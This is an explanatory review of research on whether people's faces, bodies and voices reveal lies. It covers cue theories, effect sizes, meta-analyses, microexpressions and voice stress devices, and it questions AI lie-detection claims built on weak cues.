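# Do facial expression and tone of voice reveal deception, and what can AI systems infer from them?

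## Why would a lie show in the face or voice, and how is a cue measured?

Deception detection is the attempt to tell from a person's behaviour, speech or bodily responses whether they are lying. Police interviewers, border officers and employers do it informally every day. When researchers working with the psychologist Charles Bond asked people in 58 countries how they can tell that someone is lying, 64% answered that liars look away, the most common answer in 51 of the countries (Vrij and Fisher, *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, 2020). Developers have since built similar expectations into software that analyses video and sound, and have also built software meant to read emotion from a face. Whether any of this can work depends on why lying should change a person's visible or audible behaviour, and on how large the change must be for an observer to use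 it.

Deception is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car is mistaken, and reading the witness's face cannot expose the error, because the witness believes it. In *Telling Lies* (1992), the American psychologist Paul Ekman added the conditions that the target has not asked to be misled and that the liar gives no warning. A poker bluff is not a lie under Ekman's definition, because the rules of the game serve as the warning. Ekman also counted concealment as lying, and thought that liars prefer it to invention because they do not have to make up a story and remember it.

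A cue is any observable behaviour whose frequency or strength differs between lying and truth-telling. Visual cues include facial expression, gaze and movement. Vocal cues are qualities of speech such as pitch, pauses and rate. Verbal cues are the words and their content, such as how many details a story contains. All of these cues are probabilistic. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, gives the example of pitch, which is on average slightly higher in lies than in truths, although a person whose pitch rises has not necessarily begun to lie.

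### Theories of why cues appear

The modern study of the subject starts with *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969), which is about psychiatric interviews. In one example, a depressed patient feigns optimism to leave hospital. The patient has to suppress the signs of one feeling and perform another, and either task can go wrong. Ekman and Friesen used "leakage" for behaviour that reveals the hidden information itself, such as a moment of visible sadness, and "deception clue" for behaviour that shows only that something is amiss, such as a smile that lasts too long.

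Ekman and Friesen also argued that some parts of the body are harder to control than others. The face moves fast, can form many distinguishable patterns and is nearly always in view, so other people watch it and comment on it, and we learn to monitor our own. People rarely comment on someone's feet. Ekman and Friesen inferred that liars work hardest on controlling the face and neglect the hands and legs, which should therefore reveal more. But facial muscles react so quickly that an expression can start before the person notices and stops it, so they concluded that the face is "equipped to lie the most and leak the most". The idea of the microexpression, a betraying expression that lasts a fraction of a second, comes from this argument.

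In *Telling Lies*, Ekman extended the argument to the voice, which emotion changes in ways that speakers find hard to hide. He named three feelings that a liar might show without meaning to: fear of being caught, guilt, and pleasure in fooling someone. None of the three occurs only in lying, and Ekman wrote that there is "no sign of deceit itself".

In 1981, Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal proposed a broader account, in which lying can produce cues in four ways. It may raise general bodily arousal, which could widen the pupils or raise the pitch of the voice. It may bring on particular emotions. It may take more mental effort than telling the truth, since the liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent, and that effort could show as hesitation. Finally, liars may try to control their behaviour to look honest, which may make them seem stiff or rehearsed.

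Levine groups these accounts as cue theories because they share three claims, that lying puts a person in a different psychological state from telling the truth, that this state produces observable behaviour, and that an observer can therefore infer the lie from the behaviour. The inference fails if either of the first two claims is false.

The second link is the awkward one, since the different states push behaviour in different directions. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Nonverbal cues to deception*, set out what each approach leads one to expect of a liar before they ran an experiment in China:

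| Behaviour | Emotion | Mental effort | Attempted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching one's own face, hands or body | More | Less | Less |
| Looking away from the interviewer | More | More | Less |
| Gestures that illustrate speech, and other body movements | None stated | Less | Less |

Their 50 participants touched themselves more and looked away for longer when lying. The increase in self-touching favours the emotion account, while looking away fits the emotion and effort accounts equally well. If the liars had kept their hands still, the effort or control account could have explained that just as easily. Ekman and Friesen had already allowed for both outcomes by listing both restless legs and the absence of a speaker's usual gestures as clues to deception.

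Vrij and Fisher describe two experiments in which volunteers crossed on a ferry, some of them smuggling an object. The smugglers said afterwards that they had felt considerably more nervous than the others. Observers who watched videos of the volunteers saw no difference in nervousness in one experiment, and in the other they thought the smugglers looked less nervous than the innocent passengers. Vrij and Fisher attribute this to liars suppressing signs of nerves and to hard thinking, which reduces movement in any case.

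Levine objects that this family of theories seems impossible to refute. If the expected cue doesn't appear, a proponent can say that the stakes were too low to arouse emotion, and then cite the cue's absence as evidence that the stakes were too low.

DePaulo (1992), in *Nonverbal Behavior and Self-Presentation*, treated expressive behaviour as something people constantly use to manage the impression they make, with success that depends partly on their motivation and confidence. An honest job applicant still sits up straight, smiles and hides a trembling hand. On this view, honest and dishonest performances are psychologically much alike, so the differences between them should be slight. Vrij and Fisher partly disagree, because they hold that truth tellers worry less about how they come across and so adjust their behaviour less. They differ from DePaulo over how hard honest people try to look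 honest, which probably varies with the setting. An innocent suspect in a police station has a strong reason to try, while someone chatting to a friend may make no effort at all.

### The Othello error and the usable cue

Honest people under suspicion also feel fear, which can be mistaken for a sign of lying. Ekman named this mistake the Othello error, after Shakespeare's play. Othello accuses his wife Desdemona of adultery and tells her that her supposed lover, Cassio, is dead. She weeps, and Othello takes the tears for grief over Cassio. She is distressed because she has lost the one witness who could clear her and her husband is about to kill her, but her face doesn't show the cause. Ekman adds in *Errors in Detecting Lies* that an innocent suspect who is afraid of looking guilty may try to hide the fear, leaving a trace only in the eyebrows. A liar who hides a fear of being caught is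 likely to show the same trace. Even a camera that measured fear without error couldn't tell the two apart by their fear or their attempts to hide it.

A cue is useful for detecting lies only if it occurs in most lies, is rare in truthful statements, and means the same thing in different people and situations. If a cue is missing from many lies, its absence means little. Signs of fear fail the second condition because truthful people often show them too. The National Academies' *Hiding and Detecting Deception*, a review of experiments up to about 1991 for the US government's scientific advisers, describes an experiment in which gaze failed the third. Volunteers played a Soviet ambassador in a 15-minute press interview and were honest, evasive or deceptive about Soviet policy. How much they looked at the interviewer correlated with how involved they felt among honest speakers, but with stress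 among evasive ones.

Some people habitually pause, fidget or give roundabout answers, and a stranger may take this for lying. Ekman called this the Brokaw hazard, after the television interviewer Tom Brokaw, who took convoluted replies as a sign of lying. *Telling Lies* recommends comparing people with their own usual behaviour, ideally over several meetings. This baseline helps with lifelong habits but does much less to prevent the Othello error, because an accusation changes the behaviour of honest people too.

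### How strong is a cue?

Researchers express the strength of a cue as an effect size, d, which is the average for liars minus the average for truth tellers, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary around their average). Suppose truth tellers have an average pitch of 120 hertz with a standard deviation of 20, and liars average 124 with the same standard deviation. Then d = (124 − 120) / 20 = 0.20.

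To turn d into accuracy, imagine an observer who knows both averages and calls every voice above the midpoint, 122 hertz, a lie. The midpoint lies half of d below the liars' average, measured in standard deviations. If pitch follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the share of liars above the midpoint is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) stands for the proportion of a normal distribution that falls below a point x standard deviations above its average. By symmetry the same share of truth tellers falls below the midpoint. With equal numbers of lies and truths, then:

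accuracy = Φ(d/2)

The same result follows from the overlap between the two groups, which is 2Φ(−|d|/2) according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R. The observer's lowest possible error rate is half the overlap. At d = 0.20 the groups overlap by 92%, so the best accuracy from the cue is about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best accuracy is about 61% at d = 0.55 and about 69% at d = 1.0. An observer would need a cue with a d of nearly 2.6 to be right 90% of the time from that cue alone.

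In the ferry experiments, smugglers reported more nervousness than innocent passengers did, by d = 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. By the formula, an observer who could read those feelings directly, rather than through the face or voice, would still have sorted the passengers correctly only about 64% and 62% of the time.

The formula assumes that both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, according to the easystats project, which publishes software for such conversions. The spreads may differ if lying makes some people freeze and others fidget. The two groups could then have the same average, and d would be zero even though lying had changed everyone's behaviour. A detector that flagged both extremes could be more accurate than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the observer knows beforehand where the midpoint lies and which side of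 it indicates lying, but a midpoint taken from one group of people may be wrong for the next.

Combining cues can raise the maximum accuracy, though slowly. Eight unrelated cues of d = 0.20 each would together act like one cue of about d = 0.57, enough for 61% accuracy. But as Levine points out, cues tend to occur together. A nervous person may fidget, stammer and look away at the same time, so the second and third signs add little information to the first.

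Effect size differs from statistical significance. A result is significant if it would rarely arise by chance when lies and truths did not differ. With enough participants, even a tiny difference can be significant, so a "significant cue to deception" may be of no practical use to an interviewer.

d can also be used to compare the effect of lying with the ordinary differences between people. In an experiment published in 2005, Levine and colleagues had two speakers each record four truths and four lies. Four of the eight cues measured differed between lies and truths, by d = 0.20 to 0.35, all in the opposite direction from earlier research. The two speakers differed from each other on seven of the eight, by as much as 2.72. Two speakers are a very small sample, but the gap is wide enough to explain why an observer is so easily misled when meeting someone for the first time.

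The base rate is the share of statements or people in a population that are deceptive. Experimenters usually set it at 50%, but it is far lower among airline passengers, so a positive result from the same test is less likely to be correct for them.

### How researchers know who lied

All of these calculations require ground truth, which is independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie. Laboratory researchers get it by arranging the lies themselves, and how they do this affects what they can find.

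The simplest design is the instructed lie, in which the experimenter tells people to lie and therefore knows exactly who lied. In Ekman's best-known experiment, student nurses watched a pleasant film of the ocean and described their feelings honestly. They then watched gory medical scenes while trying to persuade an interviewer that they were looking at flowers. They believed the task tested how well they would control themselves in an emergency room, which gave them a reason to try hard. But because they had permission to lie, they had little reason to feel guilty. They also lied only while watching the gory scenes, so a difference in their faces could have come from the lie or from the gore.

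A mock crime adds an offence and an accusation. Li and colleagues had half of their participants take 200 yuan from a wallet, hide it and deny the theft to an interviewer in police uniform. The other half played poker in the room where the money went missing and answered truthfully. Participants would earn an extra 20 yuan (about €2.50) if they convinced the interviewer and would have to write a statement if they didn't. They had little fear of punishment, since 82% thought it unlikely that they would have to write anything. Another weakness is that the thieves claimed to have played poker but had only read a description of the game. Their behaviour may partly reflect the difficulty of recounting an event they hadn't experienced. Many real liars avoid this difficulty by describing something that did happen to them on another day.

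In a cheating game, participants choose whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. They play a quiz or puzzle for money, get a chance to cheat while the experimenter is out of the room, and are later asked whether they did. Researchers learn who cheated from a hidden camera or an accomplice. The lies are unsanctioned and closer to those of daily life, but the experimenter cannot control who tells them. People who cheat and then deny it may differ in temperament from people who play fair. Some cheaters also confess, so the study can end up with few liars.

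Critics object that too little is at stake in all these designs, and that real liars would show more signs of lying. The National Academies' review gives this some support, citing two experiments in which observers who could see the speakers caught highly motivated liars more often than casual ones. Vrij and Fisher reply that a later meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, found the same pattern of behaviour at low and high stakes. They suggest that high stakes also make honest people more nervous, so the difference between liars and truth-tellers stays the same. They also cite recordings of police interviews with people suspected of murder, rape and arson, in which the suspects moved less when they lied. Such recordings have the high stakes that laboratory studies lack, but it is harder to be certain who is lying. Researchers can score only the statements that other evidence confirms or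 refutes, so they can't count lies that no one uncovered.

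## How much do liars differ from truth tellers in face, body and voice?

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), the broadest meta-analysis, pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 116 studies. About two-thirds of the cues were visual or vocal, and the rest concerned what people said. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments in which people lied or told the truth as instructed and had little to gain or lose. In others, participants sat alone and tried to hide a feeling or pain.

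Researchers had measured many of these cues only a few times. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, cite a count by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, who found that 14 of the 50 cues examined in at least six studies differed reliably between liars and truth tellers. If lying changed nothing, two or three would have passed the usual significance test by chance, so 14 is some evidence that lying affects behaviour. But the reliable effects were small, ranging from d = 0.12 for how pleasant the face looked to d = 0.55 for "verbal and vocal immediacy", meaning how direct, clear and personal a speaker sounds. Liars scored lower on both.

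Of the 50 cues, 35 were at least partly visual or vocal, and 25 of those showed no relationship with lying. The other 10 had an average effect size (d) of about 0.26. Under the formula Φ(d/2), a cue of that size gives at most 55% accuracy. The full range of effect sizes, from 0.12 to 0.55, corresponds to a maximum accuracy of 52% to 61%.

Several of the stronger cues are general impressions, which are harder to define than a blink or a nod. Liars seemed more nervous (d = 0.27) and more uncertain (0.30), and their voices sounded more tense (0.26). They also gave fewer details (−0.30), but that is a difference in what they said rather than in how they looked or sounded.

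The cues that people commonly look for did worse. According to Levine, people expect liars to look away and act nervous. The second column of the table below shows what that expectation implies for each behaviour. The third column gives the 2003 effects, where a positive number means that liars did more of it. The last column gives the size, but not the direction, of each difference in two smaller meta-analyses by Sporer and Schwandt (2006 and 2007).

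| Behaviour | Common picture of a liar | DePaulo and colleagues, d | Sporer and Schwandt, size of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | Less | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fidgeting of any kind | More | 0.16 | Not listed |
| Touching or scratching oneself | More | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Smiling | More, to cover nerves | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Blinking | More | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gestures that illustrate speech | More | −0.14 | 0.03 |
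| Pitch of the voice | Higher | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Delay before answering | Longer | 0.02 | 0.21 |

In the 32 studies of eye contact, the average difference between liars and truth tellers was almost exactly zero. Someone who judged by gaze alone would be right about 50.2% of the time. Liars did speak at a higher pitch, as expected, but someone who judged by pitch alone would still be right only about 54% of the time. Liars also used slightly fewer gestures to illustrate their speech, contrary to the common belief that they gesture more.

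Sporer and Schwandt's 2006 analysis used stricter inclusion rules than DePaulo and colleagues' and covered 41 studies of nine features of speech, including pauses, speech errors and speaking rate. Only pitch and response latency (the delay before answering) rose reliably in lies. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (Spence, Villar and Arciuli, 2012) reports Sporer and Schwandt's effect sizes as d = 0.268 for pitch and 0.177 for latency, whereas Levine gives the 0.18 and 0.21 in the table. By either account, each cue alone gives 54% or 55% accuracy.

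For visual behaviour, Sporer and Schwandt's 2007 analysis found reliable differences between liars and truth tellers in head nods (an effect size of 0.18), foot and leg movements (0.13) and hand movements (0.38). The effect for hand movements would allow 58% accuracy in telling the two groups apart, but DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 analysis had found an effect of 0.00 for the same behaviour. Levine checked whether newer studies explained the discrepancy and found that the later figure rested on less data, with 308 people in five studies compared with 951 people in 29 studies for the earlier one.

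### Why the published effects may be too large

Levine noticed that the measured effects of cues to deception shrink as evidence builds up. In the first large meta-analysis, which Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal published in 1981, the effect size was 2.26 for pitch and 1.49 for pupil size. An effect of 2.26 would let an observer tell lies from truths with 87% accuracy by pitch alone. By 2003, the estimates had fallen to 0.21 for pitch and 0.39 for pupil size.

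Single experiments can also find large differences that nearly vanish when many studies are combined. In 1985, deTurck and Miller compared liars with truth tellers, including some truth tellers they had deliberately aroused so that tension alone could not explain the results. Six behaviours distinguished the liars, with effects from 0.72 to 1.18. For four of these behaviours (touching oneself, pausing, delay before answering and length of answer), the 2003 meta-analysis found effects between −0.03 and 0.02.

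The same pattern appears when cues are compared at one point in time. Using figures from *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), Levine found that the most-studied cues tended to have the smallest effects. This is partly because an average of three small studies is more likely to land far from zero by chance than an average of 30, which is also a reason to distrust large effects that rest on few studies.

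Publication bias would inflate the figures further. Journals are more likely to publish a significant result than a null one, and a meta-analysis can only include results that can be found. Suppose 1,000 teams each compare 40 liars with 40 truth tellers on a behaviour that lying doesn't affect. About 25 teams will find a significant difference in the expected direction by chance, with an average d of about 0.52. If journals publish all 25 of these results and one in ten of the rest, the published average will be about 0.10, even though the true difference is zero. That is close to the 0.12 for facial pleasantness.

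In 2019, Timothy Luke ran simulations of this kind on the actual literature. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reports his finding that a slight bias towards significant results would be enough to produce the published record even if people could not use any verbal or nonverbal cue to spot a lie. This doesn't prove that every cue is worthless, because a set of weak but real cues could produce much the same record. But it does mean the published averages are poor evidence for an effect as small as 0.2.

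Luke also argued that loose definitions had inflated the estimates. Researchers have to decide what counts as a fidget, a pause or a nervous look, and each choice gives them another chance to find a difference. In the table, for example, fidgeting of any kind has an effect of 0.16, but fidgeting by touching oneself has an effect of −0.01. A team that chose between the two measures after seeing the data could report either a cue or no cue.

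According to Brennen and Magnussen, researchers now agree that they have found no strong and reliable nonverbal cue to deception in more than 50 years and several hundred studies, but they disagree about whether it is worth looking for one.

### Different speakers and languages

A cue's average effect could also be near zero because lying affects it differently in different people. Pitch is a good cue to examine because every meta-analysis so far has linked it to lying. Spence and colleagues interviewed 19 Italian speakers living in Sydney, with an average age of 56, who gave true and false opinions on social issues without time to prepare. The study compared each person's lies with the same person's truths, which removes the large natural differences between voices. Pitch did not differ significantly, but the speakers talked more slowly and took longer to answer when lying. An earlier study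 of 31 male Italian students found higher and more variable pitch in lies, and no significant change in speaking rate.

The two studies differ in method and in the speakers' age and sex, and 19 people are too few to rule out a small rise in pitch. The results therefore cannot establish that pitch fails as a cue in Italian, though they show that a result from one group of speakers is weak evidence about another, even within a language.

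How fast liars speak seems to depend on preparation. Sporer and Schwandt found that liars speak more slowly than truth tellers when they have little time to plan, and faster when they have had a chance to rehearse. Averaging the two conditions would partly cancel these differences. Liars may also deliberately control how soon they answer. Some studies found that liars answered sooner than truth tellers, and the researchers suggested that liars hurry because they think a quick answer sounds honest.

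Ordinary speech also differs between languages. Russian speakers leave longer pauses in informal monologues than English speakers, and Italians pause longer than English speakers when reading aloud. An interviewer who has learned to judge suspicious pauses in English would start with the wrong baseline. Spence and colleagues note that most research on speech and lying has used English speakers, and that much of the work in other languages has examined writing or transcripts, which leave out the voice.

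In the 2005 experiment with two speakers, Levine and colleagues found that each speaker's behaviour also varied between messages by as much as d = 0.84, even when honesty stayed the same. That is about four times the average effect of lying on pitch.

### Do several cues together reveal more?

Matsumoto and Wilson think that critics have drawn too broad a conclusion from the 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues. Both have ties to Humintell, a company that sells training in reading behaviour, but that doesn't make their objections wrong. One objection is that the meta-analysis examined each behaviour separately. A liar's fear might show in the voice, the effort of inventing a story in the gestures, and amusement in the face. Different liars might also give themselves away through different behaviours. Examining one behaviour at a time would then show little difference in any of them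 and miss the combined signal.

Some of the older studies did combine behaviours, with strong results. Pennebaker and Chew (1985) used several channels to classify 85% of statements correctly. Fiedler and Walka (1993) used seven channels and reported a multiple correlation, R, of 0.83. R measures how well a set of cues together predicts who is lying, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction).

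*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) pooled 144 samples in which researchers had predicted deception from two or more cues at once. It excluded machine-learning systems and included only cues that the researchers had chosen beforehand. The analysts in each study knew which statements were lies and weighted the cues to best separate them from the truths. The average R was 0.52, which would correspond to about 73% accuracy.

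An equation built this way also fits chance patterns in its own data. With k irrelevant cues and n people, R² will average k/(n − 1) by chance. The average sample had 64 people, and the average study used about nine cues, excluding one that used 255. Nine cues unrelated to lying would therefore give, on average, R² = 9/63 = 0.14, or an R of about 0.38. To correct for this, Hartwig and Bond used a formula to estimate how well a typical equation would work on new statements. This lowered R to 0.42, equivalent to d = 0.93 and an accuracy of 67.9%. They did not test the equations on new people.

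Most of the cues behind the 68% came from what people said or wrote, although Matsumoto and Wilson cite it as a finding about clusters of nonverbal behaviour. On average, 48% of the cues in a study concerned the content of speech and 14% came from writing, while 20% were visible and 11% vocal. The rest were overall impressions, such as nervousness. Hartwig and Bond found that the mix of cues made no significant difference to the result, so face and voice may reveal lies about as well as words do. But they gave no separate accuracy for face and voice, and a comparison between such varied studies could easily miss a moderate difference.

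The 68% figure is also hard to reconcile with the tiny average effects of individual cues. Within a typical study, the best single cue had a correlation of 0.43 with lying, which Levine converts to d = 0.95. No cue comes near that when averaged across studies. This is partly because the best of nine cues in a small sample will look strong by luck. Averaging across studies also cancels effects that go in opposite directions, while accuracy within a study counts both. Suppose pitch is half a standard deviation higher in lies in one study and half a standard deviation lower in another. Each team can report a cue that gives 60% accuracy, yet the average effect is zero. The rule from the first study would be right only 40% of the time for speakers in the second.

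Levine found reversals of this kind in the 2005 recordings, and takes them as a sign that cues depend on the speaker, message and situation. That would explain why 96% of Hartwig and Bond's samples had an R of at least 0.20 while the individual cues kept failing to replicate. The correction formula doesn't deal with this problem, because it estimates performance on further statements of the same kind, from the same sort of people, and assumes that the cues keep their meaning.

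Hartwig and Bond point to the consistency of their results as a strength. Relative to its average, R varied less between samples than effects did in 300 of 355 other areas of social psychology. However, R can't be negative, and chance always pushes it upwards, so some of that consistency comes from the measure. R could also be similar across studies even if different behaviours revealed the lies in each one.

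Levine proposes fitting the equation to one set of people and testing it on another before publishing. Matsumoto and Wilson partly accept the criticism, saying in a footnote that equations with many behaviours fit better simply because they contain more predictors, and that a result tuned to one dataset may not replicate. Their objection is a reasonable argument for studying combinations of behaviours, but the studies they cite don't show that a given combination works on people whose data weren't used to fit it.

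### Do high stakes bring the cues out?

The 2003 meta-analysis gives some support to the complaint that too little is at stake in laboratory lies. DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake rather than money. Frank and Svetieva, quoted by Matsumoto and Wilson, cite effects of 0.59 for pitch and 0.35 for looking or sounding nervous among motivated speakers, while neither effect differed reliably from zero among unmotivated ones.

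These effects are larger than the overall averages, but an effect of 0.59 still gives only 62% accuracy. Most participants in such experiments are also much less motivated than a suspect in a murder inquiry.

Hartwig and Bond compared lies across a wider range of stakes. Sixteen of their samples came from highly motivated people in natural settings, mostly people covering up a crime and a few making false allegations of sexual abuse. The average R was 0.55 in those samples, 0.48 with moderate motivation and 0.54 with none, and the differences were not significant. Lies told with strong emotion were only slightly easier to detect than others (0.55 against 0.51). Lies told by students were about as detectable as lies told by other people, which answers another common criticism of laboratory studies.

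The two findings can both be true because DePaulo and colleagues measured whether particular behaviours change in a consistent direction, whereas R measures whether any combination of behaviours separates the lies in a given study. High stakes might make a rise in pitch more dependable without much changing the total information the cues provide. Porter and ten Brinke have suggested that serious lies show different cues from trivial ones, a possibility Hartwig and Bond did not test. Sixteen samples is also a small number, and because most of the cues were verbal, the analysis could have missed a stronger signal in the face or voice.

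Much like Vrij and Fisher, Hartwig and Bond attribute the lack of a difference to the effect of pressure on honest people. Matsumoto's own experiments support this explanation. In two mock-crime studies with moderate stakes, both truth tellers and liars reported stronger emotions than usual. The increase was about the same in both groups in one study but differed in the other.

Matsumoto and Wilson reply that stress that both groups share can't explain a difference between them. They recommend having each person answer some questions truthfully and others with a lie, then comparing the two sets of answers. Like Ekman's baseline, this controls for nervous temperaments but does less to prevent the Othello error.

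Their remaining objection is that the studies in the 2003 meta-analysis recorded facial behaviour such as brow movements, sneers, lip stretching and smiles of any kind, but almost none sorted it into expressions of particular emotions. An average difference of zero for smiling could therefore hide a difference in the kinds of smile that liars and truth tellers show, which Ekman and colleagues had reported in 1988. Matsumoto and Wilson say that later studies with real stakes have "invariably" found that facial expressions of emotion separate liars from truth tellers. The five papers they cite come from two research groups, one of them Matsumoto's, so the claim needs independent replication.

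One of the five is a 2012 study by ten Brinke and Porter of televised appeals for missing relatives. About half of the speakers had murdered the missing relative, so the stakes of their lies were very high. Matsumoto and Wilson count the study among those in which facial expressions helped to distinguish liars from truth tellers, while Patterson and colleagues (2023) cite it as one in which microexpressions failed to do so. The two readings are compatible, because ordinary expressions that last a second or more can differ between the groups even when very brief ones don't.

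But lying in these appeals is unusual because a killer has to fake grief and hope in front of cameras, while an innocent relative probably feels both. Any difference in their faces may come from the killer's lack of grief. Someone who denies stealing a wallet doesn't have to fake grief, so a detector trained on these appeals could find no useful cues in a police interview about a theft.

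## Can fleeting expressions or voice stress devices catch what ordinary cues miss?

Liars can partly control their gaze, gestures and smiles, which may be one reason these cues are so weak. Ekman and others have therefore looked for signals that liars can't control, especially microexpressions. Several companies sell software that they say finds such signals in the voice.

### Do microexpressions reveal hidden feelings?

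According to ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011), the idea goes back to 1872, when Charles Darwin suggested that people cannot completely hold back some of the facial movements that accompany emotion, and cannot make others at will when they fake one. Later researchers added a mechanism in which regions deep in the brain produce emotional expressions, while deliberate ones start in the motor cortex. A person who tries to hide a strong feeling activates both, and the emotional expression may flash across the face before the deliberate one covers it.

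A microexpression can expose a liar only if such brief expressions occur, they come from an emotion the person is hiding, and hiding an emotion is a sign of lying.

Fleeting facial expressions, known as microexpressions, do occur. Haggard and Isaacs noticed them in films of psychotherapy in 1966, and Ekman and Friesen found them in interviews with depressed patients in 1974. Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke counted them under controlled conditions in *Reading Between the Lies* (2008). Participants looked at disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures. They either showed what they felt or deceived by feigning an emotion, keeping a neutral expression or covering one emotion with another. The researchers then examined 697 expressions frame by frame (104,550 frames in all) for microexpressions lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second.

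Porter and colleagues found microexpressions in 2% of 697 expressions, or about 14, and in 22% of participants. All were partial, appearing in either the upper or the lower face but never both. In a later analysis of 1,711 expressions, they again found no complete microexpressions, and only a quarter of participants showed partial ones. This rarity limits the use of microexpressions in detecting deception. If half of the 697 expressions were deceptive, and all 14 microexpressions fell among them, an observer who spotted every one would have caught only 4% of the deceptions.

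The 2008 experiment better supports the broader idea that hidden emotions leak. Every participant showed an emotion that didn't fit the intended expression at least once. These mismatches were more common when people masked one emotion with another than when they showed a genuine one, and they lasted longer than a microexpression. However, each participant made many expressions, so "at least once" is an easy threshold to meet, and untrained observers did only slightly better than chance at spotting the deception. Blinking rose when people masked an emotion and fell when they kept a neutral face, so hiding an emotion could either raise or lower it.

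Porter told Dalhousie University (2008) that nobody can completely control their face, so a really important lie will show. Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, cite Porter's experiment when they say that the microexpression hypothesis has no scientific support. Porter's data do show some leakage, but they don't show that an observer could use microexpressions to catch it. The participants were also lying only about their feelings.

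The link with lying is weaker still. An innocent suspect may also hide fear or anger, and microexpressions did not separate the killers from the honest relatives in the televised appeals. The best later support comes from a mock-crime experiment in which members of the public, some of whom intended a malicious act, went through a screening interview. Negative expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds distinguished the liars. The researchers also tried limits of 0.3 and 0.2 seconds but didn't report a difference for either. Porter and ten Brinke counted an expression as a microexpression only if it lasted 0.2 seconds or less. The finding needs repeating with one limit chosen in advance.

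### Does learning to spot them help?

Ekman's company sells a roughly 75-minute online course on recognizing brief facial expressions. Paul Ekman Group's *Micro Expressions Training Tool* recommends the course for people whose work requires them to detect deception, such as police and security staff. A trainee could become much better at naming brief expressions without becoming better at detecting lies, so the two skills need separate tests.

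In 2019, Jordan and colleagues tested whether the microexpression training improved lie detection. They compared people who had taken the training with people who had taken a bogus course and people who had taken none. The bogus course was meant to separate the effect of learning about microexpressions from the effect of having any training at all. The videos participants judged included real liars with a great deal at stake. Brennen and Magnussen report that all three groups scored below chance.

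Other experiments had similar results. Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues found that people's skill at recognising microexpressions and subtle expressions was unrelated to how accurately they judged lies. In a 2019 experiment, training made older adults better at recognising emotions, but only the untrained older adults improved at detecting deceit. Microexpressions are rare, which would explain these results, since even a perfect trainee would usually have none to see.

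Ekman has continued to defend microexpressions as a cue to deception. Salon's *No, you can't really tell if someone is lying* (2022), by a psychologist who studies deception and thinks microexpression training is worthless, quotes him calling them "one of the most effective nonverbal behaviors to monitor". At 90 he still ranked them among the most reliable signs, in Paul Ekman Group's *Wizards of Lie Detection*, though he granted that no behaviour is a certain sign of lying. This fits his older view that a microexpression reveals a concealed emotion and that the interviewer must then find out why the person concealed it. If so, trainees should be judged on whether they ask better questions, which a test with recorded videos can't measure. But the company markets the course as a way to detect deception, and the course has failed at that.

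Newer work has mostly refined the recognition of microexpressions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The establishment of dynamic microexpression training tool*, point out that Ekman's course uses still pictures of expressions set against a neutral face. They imitated movement by showing five photographs of an expression growing stronger and then weaker, for 167 milliseconds in total, between two longer views of another expression. The 94 Chinese students in their analysis recognised more of these expressions after training. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may come from practice, since each stage had 312 trials. The expressions were posed, and the students did not judge any lies.

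Some developers of AI systems nevertheless assume that microexpressions are linked to lying. *Multimodal Behavioral Sensors for Lie Detection* (October 2025) describes microexpressions as useful because people can't consciously suppress them, although it concedes that the available datasets are small and lack diversity. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) calls microexpressions and subtle expressions reliable and valid signals of dishonesty. A camera can detect brief movements that people miss, but this helps identify liars only if liars make those movements more often.

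### Voice stress analysis

In 1971 the British physiologist Olof Lippold described how a tensed muscle trembles about ten times a second. In the early 1970s companies began building voice stress devices to detect lies, on the theory that the muscles controlling the vocal cords tremble in the same way, at 8 to 12 hertz (cycles per second), and that the stress of lying changes the tremor.

The best-known product is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), made by the US company NITV. According to its manual, as described in *Using Technology to Separate Truth from Lies* (2020), stress reduces the tremor. The software graphs each answer, and the graph should look like an upside-down V if the person is calm and have a flattened top if the person is stressed. The examiner mixes questions about the crime with harmless ones and has the person tell a lie for comparison.

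In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* (2007), the Swedish phonetics professors Eriksson and Lacerda checked the theory behind voice stress devices against research on muscles. Lippold had studied limbs and fingers, and his article never mentioned psychological stress. They found only one direct test of the larynx, from 1981. Researchers put wire electrodes into two of a young man's larynx muscles and recorded his biceps for comparison. The biceps trembled at 9 hertz, as expected, but the larynx muscles showed no regular rhythm between 1 and 20 hertz while he held a vowel.

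That was one man, and Eriksson and Lacerda accept that the larynx might have a tremor at some other frequency. Muscles that move the eye, for example, tremble at about 84 hertz. For the theory to work, the tremor would also have to be detectable in recorded speech, change with stress within a word as short as "no", and change differently with the stress of lying than with other stress. At 10 hertz, one cycle takes a tenth of a second, which is longer than most individual speech sounds, and the larynx may readjust several times in that period.

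At least one device didn't measure the supposed tremor. In 2002, Haddad and colleagues fed artificial tones with tremors of 1 to 25 hertz into a competing product, the Diogenes Lantern. Its stress reading hardly changed, and the device was instead responding to changes in sound energy between 20 and 40 hertz.

### Layered voice analysis

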